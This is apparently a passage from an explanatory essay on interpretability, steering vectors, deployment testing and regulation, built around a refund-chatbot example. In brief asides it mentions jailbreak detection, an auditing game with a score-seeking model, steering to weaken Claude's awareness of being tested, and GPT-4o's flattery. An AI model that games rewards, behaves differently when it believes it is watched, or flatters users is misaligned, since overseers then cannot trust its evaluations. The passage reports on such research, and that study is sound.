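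This overturns part of the earlier verdict. It also supports the labels as explanations, because features chosen only by when they were active also produced the matching topic. But the method keeps at most the 50 best matches from each site. An engineer who needs to control a particular behaviour may find no good feature for it, or may find one that is missing from an autoencoder trained from another seed.

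For a shop that wants correct refunds, prompting is the right comparison for feature steering, though Jørgensen and Hansen think it can seem unfair because developers train these models to follow instructions. Jørgensen and Hansen call feature steering "controlled damage" and expect it to be more useful in research than in products.

### Sparse autoencoders in practical work

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind had high hopes for sparse autoencoders, and in 2025 they tested them on a practical task, detecting harmful requests. Some requests were disguised by jailbreaks (tricks for getting round a model's refusals) that were absent from the training examples. The team expected a classifier built on a few readable features to handle new jailbreaks better than one that used all of the model's activity, because the simpler classifier would have less chance to learn accidental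 patterns.

An ordinary linear probe was better than classifiers built on autoencoder features at detecting harmful requests of unfamiliar kinds. The probe scored above 0.999 on these requests, where 1 means that it ranked every harmful request above every harmless one. Classifiers that used a single feature were much worse. Those that used about 20 features did well on familiar kinds of request but clearly worse on new ones. Training the autoencoders further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

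The features did help the team find a flaw in its data. One of the features that best separated harmful from harmless examples responded to question marks, because the harmless examples included questions and the harmful ones were all instructions. The linear probe would presumably have learned this shortcut too, so the autoencoder contributed to the probe's near-perfect score. But *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) reports that simpler methods can find such flaws about as well. Smith and colleagues decided to give basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority, though they still expected the autoencoders to be useful for exploring strange failures.

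Marks, whose team had run the auditing game with the score-seeking model, disputed what the experiment showed. Marks argued that even an autoencoder that split the activity perfectly into human concepts might not have won, because a classifier restricted to a few concepts does not necessarily do better on new cases. Marks thinks a fairer test is to have a person use their understanding to decide which features to keep. Marks had done this with a classifier that guessed people's professions partly from their gender. Removing the gender features made the classifier rely less on gender, without any examples labelled by gender. Deleting gendered words from the text was later found to work well too, and Marks accepts that this means the task was easier than it had seemed.

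A member of the DeepMind team replied that the decision rested on several failed applications, not only this one. That is the better argument, because failure on one unsuitable task is weak evidence, but a major advance should have beaten simple methods on at least one important task.

Newer evidence supports the same conclusion. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) used artificial data in which the researchers knew every true feature. Three of four leading sparse autoencoder designs accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data but recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features.

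### When steering pushes the wrong way

A steering vector that works on average can fail on many individual inputs. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, computed vectors for 40 sets of multiple-choice questions, most of them about a model's character or opinions. They applied each vector at seven strengths, from −1.5 to 1.5, and measured how much the score of the desired option rose as the strength increased.

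The effect varied widely between questions on every set, and on some questions the score moved in the wrong direction. On several sets this happened for almost half the questions. These reversals can't be seen in an average. For example, if a vector raises the score by 2 points on 60 questions and lowers it by 1 point on the other 40, the average still rises by 0.8 points.

Some of the variation came from the answer format. A vector might work better when the desired answer was "B" than when it was "A", even though the researchers had balanced the letters when they computed it, so it had captured something besides the intended trait. The vectors usually kept some of their effect when the researchers changed the instructions in the prompt, but for several traits they became much weaker. They worked best where the model behaved similarly under the old and new prompts, which is a drawback for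 anyone trying to make a model do what it normally doesn't.

These were multiple-choice tests on two models that are now old, but the problem persists. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) still starts from unreliable effects and looks for their causes in the models' activity. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) reports that other researchers have linked reliability to how clearly examples with the behaviour separate from examples without it in the activity. If so, an engineer could estimate how reliably a vector will work before using it.

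Steering also affects other abilities. In AxBench, every increase in strength made the models worse at following the request, with every steering method. Later studies found that steering reduced accuracy and text quality, so recent methods limit how much a vector may reduce the model's abilities or shift its probabilities. For the shop, a vector that halves the wrong refunds on coats would be a poor repair if it caused more wrong refunds on gift cards or made the chatbot misread order numbers.

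### Successes

Knowing the mechanism behind a model's behaviour can help people predict how the model will do on unfamiliar inputs. In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) tried to predict when Llama 3 8B would answer correctly on tasks where researchers had already found at least part of the mechanism.

In one task, the model is asked whether an item's price lies between two limits. A sound method has to compare the price with each limit, and the researchers knew which part of the model's activity represented the information needed for this. For each new question, they copied that activity into runs on other questions that the model had answered correctly. If the new price is too high, for example, the copied activity should change a "yes" to a "no". When the answers changed as they should, the researchers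 predicted that the model would answer the new question correctly.

They then replaced the dollar signs with lira signs, which doesn't affect the answer but lowered the model's accuracy from 96% to 91%. With dollar signs, a probe trained on the last token of the prompt had predicted better than the copying method, scoring 0.955 against 0.907. With lira signs, the probe's score fell to 0.627 and the copying method's to 0.856. The copying method did best on eight of ten such changes across five tasks.

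Knowing the cause helped here because the probe had learned signs of success that held only for familiar questions. This advantage depends on knowing the mechanism, though. On a mixed-subject exam, where the researchers could describe little beyond the multiple-choice format, the method did slightly worse on familiar questions than the model's own confidence. The method also predicts only whether an answer will be right, not what a wrong answer will be.

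Companies have also had some success with interventions. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) cites Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet's awareness of being tested, where simple steering worked better than complex methods. Prompt edits can't isolate that awareness, but steering lets researchers weaken it directly and see whether the model still behaves well. If the model then behaves worse, they need to rule out that the steering vector simply damaged it.

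This was used to examine a model, not to repair a product. Anthropic and OpenAI fixed the problems in Claude Code and Codex, and ChatGPT's goblin problem, by changing code, prompts and training. They did not report using any finding from inside the network to guide these fixes.

### Usefulness as the goal

Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) describes the team's move, based on its results, away from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. The team now picks problems that matter for the safety of advanced AI and measures progress on proxy tasks, which are present-day stand-ins for those problems. It recommends starting with the simplest methods, such as prompting, steering, probing and reading the model's written reasoning, and inventing new ones only when those fail.

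Tasks that use explanations to change a model's behaviour are useful because they can show that a method doesn't work. A sparse autoencoder can account for most of the variation in a model's activity and still miss nearly all the true features, so researchers who rely on that measure could improve their scores for years without discovering the problem.

One reader objected, in a comment on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, that nobody can say in advance how the most important discoveries will be useful. Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted the uses of their theories before they had them. Marks criticises DeepMind's choice of task but is closer to the team on this point, and expects that if interpretability will ever be useful, even vague and approximate versions should be useful already. A proxy task may also differ from the real problem in some way that matters, a risk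 that Barez and colleagues list among the field's open problems.

Usefulness is a sensible way to choose between tools, but it can't replace explanation altogether. Prompting came first in AxBench, and it explains nothing about how the model works. Prompting is enough for an engineer who only wants the chatbot to quote $96, but one who wants to know which other orders are at risk needs an explanation of the model's behaviour.

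### Does control show that the explanation was right?

In *Position*, Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) argue that the ability to predict and intervene is a necessary but not sufficient sign of understanding. They give the example of DALL-E 2, OpenAI's image generator, which drew mostly white men when users asked for a "CEO". OpenAI responded by adding words such as "Black" or "female" to users' prompts without telling them. This made the pictures more varied but left the bias in the network.

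A successful intervention is weaker evidence for an explanation the more easily it could have succeeded if the explanation were false. Wang and Veitch trained their edits to produce truthful answers, which gave the edits enough freedom to work even at attention heads that nobody had reason to think were special. Activation patching allows less freedom because it inserts values from the model's own run on another prompt.

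Comparisons can rule out some alternative explanations for a steering vector's effect. *How Far Can You Steer?* compares each steering vector with others of equal length, with vectors computed after shuffling the labels on the examples, and with vectors that disturb unrelated text just as much. If these other vectors change the behaviour equally well, the steering vector's supposed meaning doesn't explain its effect.

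The shop's engineer can test the colleague's claim by patching the component on new sale orders. If 80% of the old page's effect passes through it, wrong refunds should fall from 8% to about 2%. Patching other components of the same kind should reduce them much less, and the chatbot's other answers should stay the same. The engineer should write down these predictions before running the test. If wrong refunds fall to 2% whichever component the engineer patches, the colleague has found a way to suppress the error, but not how the old page causes it.

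## What engineering standards ask for and what testing can supply

The law and the industry's safety rules determine whether a company may sell a repair that works for reasons nobody understands. They may require the company to reproduce a system's behaviour, to explain it, or only to show that the system performs well enough.

### The EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act puts its strictest duties on high-risk systems. These include AI for uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring, and safety components of products covered by Annex I, such as lifts and medical devices. The shop's refund chatbot would probably fall outside both groups. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, published in July 2026, postponed the duties to 2 December 2027 for Annex III and 2 August 2028 for Annex I. Systems already on the market by the relevant date must comply only if their design later changes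 significantly, but those for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if it doesn't.

*Article 15* of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act requires high-risk systems to reach "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. The provider has to declare the accuracy levels in the instructions, but the article sets no figures. Consistent performance need not mean identical answers, because a system could score the same loan applicant differently on two days and still be equally accurate on both days. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, identify shortcomings in these provisions.

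None of these provisions requires a company to reproduce an answer. Article 12 requires high-risk systems to log events automatically, so that people can trace how the system worked and spot risks. It lists minimum contents only for remote biometric identification: when each use began and ended, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and who verified the result. An engineer couldn't replay a language model's answer from such a log, because it needn't contain the seed or the serving set-up. The Act's Annex IV requires the provider's technical file to give the versions of the system and its software, the intended hardware, and signed and dated test reports, so an inspector can check which version the company tested.

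Hatta (2026), in *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft*, proposes requiring that anyone with the declared code, data and set-up be able to rebuild exactly the same weights. Free-software projects such as Debian already pursue identical rebuilds of ordinary programs. According to Hatta, none of the main frameworks for open-source AI guarantees this for weights, even when a developer publishes the code, data and set-up.

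The duties to explain are less demanding than they sound. Annex IV requires "the general logic of the AI system and of the algorithms", the reasons for the main design choices, and an assessment of the technical measures that help users interpret outputs. A provider could plausibly meet the first requirement by describing the training method and the network's structure, without finding the cause of any particular answer. If it submitted a circuit as its explanation instead, a second analyst might well identify a different one, as Mahale found for GPT-2.

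*Article 86* gives individuals a right to an explanation. If a bank refuses someone a loan based on a high-risk system's output, the person can ask the bank for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The bank might answer that the system produced a credit score, an employee made the decision, and two missed payments counted most. The article includes no test of whether the missed payments did count most, so a rationalisation could go unnoticed.

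It is also unclear when people can start using this right. Austria's social affairs ministry (Sozialministerium, 2025) told consumers that the right would apply from 2 August 2026. The amendment kept that date but postponed the rules that define which systems are high-risk.

### Software that flies aircraft

Aviation has much more detailed rules for software. Makers of airborne software usually follow DO-178C, an industry standard that regulators accept. For software whose failure could destroy an aircraft, the maker has to trace every piece of code to a requirement and test every requirement. The tests also have to show that each condition in each decision can change the outcome on its own. If a program lowers the landing gear when the aircraft is both slow and low, one pair of tests must change only the speed and another only the height.

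A neural network can meet these rules as written without giving much assurance. Its code performs mostly the same multiplications for every input, so a single test may run nearly every line. The network's behaviour depends on its weights, and nobody can trace an individual weight to a requirement.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published non-binding guidance on machine learning in a 2024 concept paper. Under this guidance, the maker defines the conditions in which the network will operate, shows that the training and test data cover them, and measures how well the network handles data it hasn't seen. The paper also includes objectives for explanations to engineers and crews. It covers systems that assist or work with people, provided their networks stop learning before they enter service. In November 2025, EASA opened a consultation on its first proposed specifications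 for AI. Under the 2026 amendment, future EU aviation rules on AI safety components must take the AI Act's high-risk requirements into account.

Most of this concerns performance within stated conditions. The explanations support that evidence, and the guidance doesn't require the maker to reverse-engineer the network.

### The rule of three

Suppose the shop's engineer repairs the chatbot and then runs 3,000 test chats about refunds without a single wrong figure. If the true error rate is p, the probability of a clean run of n independent chats is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result:

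(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. If 3,000 chats produce no errors, the error rate is below about 0.1% with 95% confidence. If the rate were higher, a run this long without an error would happen less than 5% of the time. But a rate of 0.1% would still mean 1,000 wrong refunds in a million chats. A single error in the 3,000 would raise the limit to about 0.16%.

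The calculation assumes that the system stays the same. If the supplier changes the checkpoint the next day, the engineer has 3,000 results about a system that customers no longer use.

It also assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use. With greedy decoding and batch-invariant kernels, sending one message 3,000 times amounts to a single trial. If the test orders include no December sale orders, the result provides no evidence about the old policy page. Even a representative sample may contain too few cases of an important kind. If 1% of orders are for gift cards, about 30 of the 3,000 chats will involve one, and finding no errors in those chats shows only that the error rate for gift cards is below about 10%.

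Testing alone therefore can't show that a system meets the strictest targets. For large passenger aircraft, regulators want catastrophic failures to be rarer than about one per billion flight hours. By the rule of three, showing this for one component would take three billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 342,000 years. Butler and Finelli made this argument about ordinary software in 1993, and it is one reason DO-178C regulates how makers develop software rather than requiring a measured failure rate.

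### Right once and right every time

A high score on a standard test can hide how often a model fails when someone uses it repeatedly. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) measured this with 544 questions that are easy for people, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families, each with an original and three close variants. Every model answered every question six times without tools. The paper uses these answers to estimate the chance that a model would answer all four questions in a family correctly four times each, for a total of 16 correct answers.

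| Model | Right on one try | Right on all 16 tries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |

The five best models averaged 86% on the stricter measure. Each of their scores has a margin of error of about four to six points either way, so the order of neighbouring models is uncertain. Kelly and colleagues calculated these margins by resampling whole families of four similar questions, because treating the questions in a family as independent would have made the results look more precise than they are.

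If every answer had an independent 97% chance of being right, a model would get all 16 right only 61% of the time. The real figure is higher because the errors cluster. Across all 18 models in the study, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model always got wrong, and half from questions that it sometimes got wrong. An engineer can find the first kind by running the right question once, but needs many runs to find the second.

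The clusters were hard to predict. A model that failed one question was only slightly more likely to fail its variants. In one family, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, but few failed the other three questions. So even if the chatbot handled one order correctly, the shop can't assume that a very similar order is safe.

The exam includes only questions that at least one model had failed, so it doesn't measure how often models fail in everyday use. People answered the original questions correctly 91% of the time, but nobody tested them on the variants or asked them the same question again, so the exam doesn't show that people are more consistent than models.

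### Testing every update

A company can control a system it doesn't understand by testing each new version before customers get it. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) describes a procedure for companies that rent a model. The company writes down what the model must do, groups its tests by risk, and blocks an update if any group falls below its threshold. In the paper's example, a coding assistant must pass more than 95% of its database tests, format every output correctly and commit no security violations. Scoring each group separately matters because an update can raise the average score and still break something that used to work.

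The difficult part is deciding how many runs are enough, which Chishti and colleagues leave open. In a small trial with seven Claude models, they ran each prompt three to five times. One function passed every test one day and failed one test the next. They took this as a sign that the provider had made an unannounced change, but ordinary randomness could also explain it. A fault that occurs in 8% of runs has a 66% chance of not appearing in five runs. No finite number of runs can confirm a threshold of zero violations. By the rule of three, the shop would need 3,000 chats without a violation to support a limit of 0.1%, separately for each group of orders and again after each update.

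Staged release limits the damage from faults that the tests miss. If the shop handles 20,000 refund chats a day and gives a new version to 1% of customers, an 8% error rate produces 16 wrong quotes a day instead of 1,600. But someone has to be looking for the fault, and OpenAI wasn't measuring flattery when it tested its GPT-4o update on a few users.

In the United States, makers of medical devices can get some updates approved in advance. They send the Food and Drug Administration a plan that describes what they will change, how they will test it and what could go wrong. Changes within an approved plan don't need a new application. This suits a maker that controls its own model better than one that rents a model from a provider.

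### What scaling laws predict

Developers can also predict some results of training without explaining them. A scaling law is a formula, fitted to smaller training runs, that forecasts how a larger one will turn out. Hoffmann and colleagues (2022) fitted one for the average loss L of a language model with N parameters, trained on D tokens:

L = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

For a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, the formula gives a loss of about 1.94. Doubling the parameters would lower it to about 1.92, and doubling the training text would lower it to about 1.91. Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) reconstructed the data from a published figure and got different constants, so the general shape of the curve is more trustworthy than these exact numbers. OpenAI reported in 2023 that it had accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at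 most a ten-thousandth of the computing power.

Particular abilities are harder to forecast. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) found that a simple trend fitted only 39% of the tasks examined, and that small changes to the set-up could alter the trend completely. Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) identified one reason. A model's score on a multiple-choice test depends on how the probability it gives the right option compares with the probabilities it gives a few specific wrong ones, and the loss on ordinary text carries little information about those wrong options.

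The loss is an average over very many tokens, so differences on individual tokens largely cancel out, as they do between training runs with different seeds. A developer may be able to predict the next model's loss to two decimal places without knowing whether the model will refund too much for opened coats.

### Does safe use require a mechanism?

The philosopher Alex John London (2019) argues that medicine has long used treatments without knowing how they work. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for most of a century before anyone knew how it worked, and why lithium stabilises mood is still uncertain. On this view, careful trials justify using a drug or a medical AI system, and demanding an explanation as well could keep a more accurate system from patients.

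A plausible mechanism can also mislead. After a heart attack, people with irregular extra heartbeats are more likely to die, so doctors gave them drugs that suppress those beats. When researchers ran a large trial of two such drugs, encainide and flecainide, 63 of 755 patients on the drugs died, compared with 26 of 743 on a placebo. The drugs did suppress the extra beats, but this did not reduce the risk of death that the beats indicated.

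The opposing argument is that a trial covers only the conditions it tests. Terfenadine, an allergy drug, had seemed safe in ordinary use. In 1990 doctors reported that a woman who took it with the antifungal drug ketoconazole had developed a dangerous heart rhythm. More trials of terfenadine alone would not have revealed this danger. Ketoconazole blocks the liver enzyme that normally breaks down terfenadine, so terfenadine builds up and disturbs the heart. Knowing this, doctors could warn patients about other drugs that block the same enzyme.

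Language models differ from drugs in two ways that weaken the comparison. A drug remains the same molecule for decades, while a provider may replace a model within a year and change its filters sooner. A trial on some patients is also informative about others because people's bodies are similar, but in Humanity's First Exam, failing one question often did not mean failing close variants of it. Test evidence for language models therefore goes out of date faster and applies less widely, which strengthens the case for a causal account.

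But current methods for looking inside large networks rarely give an explanation reliable enough to extend to untested conditions, and a wrong explanation could be as misleading as the theory about heartbeats. Where failures are frequent enough to count and cheap enough to correct, as with refunds, testing is the better guide. Where a rare failure would be disastrous, neither testing nor explanation provides enough evidence today, so engineers have to limit what the network can do. Article 15 suggests backup and fail-safe plans for this purpose.

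### Models that people can read

Cynthia Rudin's *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019) argues for models that people can understand directly, because post hoc explanations of opaque models are unreliable. Rudin points out that such an explanation can't match the original model everywhere, or it would be an equivalent model and nobody would need the original. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong about the other 10%, and the user can't tell which cases those are.

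Rudin also denies that readable models must be less accurate, at least when the data consist of meaningful quantities such as age or income. The main example is COMPAS, a commercial program that some US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. A list of three rules, based only on age, sex and number of previous offences, predicted new arrests about as well as COMPAS did. Rudin argues more generally that many models often fit the same data about equally well, so at least one is likely to be simple.

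The COMPAS result is weaker evidence than it looks, because both methods are right only about two-thirds of the time, and a complicated model has little chance to do better when nobody can predict the outcome well. Rudin's argument is more tentative for text and images, which don't come as meaningful quantities, and no readable model can hold a conversation as a large language model does.

Babic and colleagues (2021) share Rudin's distrust of post hoc explanations in *Beware Explanations from AI in Health Care*, but conclude, like London, that regulators should concentrate on trials. Letting people see how a model works doesn't guarantee that they will oversee it well, either. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2021) had people estimate apartment prices with the help of a model. Those who could see a simple model's workings were better at predicting its output but worse at noticing when it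 had made a large mistake, apparently because they had too much information to attend to.

The shop can follow Rudin's advice for calculating the refund. The refund policy is already a readable rule, so an ordinary program can apply it and insert the amount into the chatbot's reply. The language model then only has to work out from the customer's message whether the coat has been opened. It can still get that wrong, for instance if the customer writes "unwrapped", so the engineer has to keep testing it.
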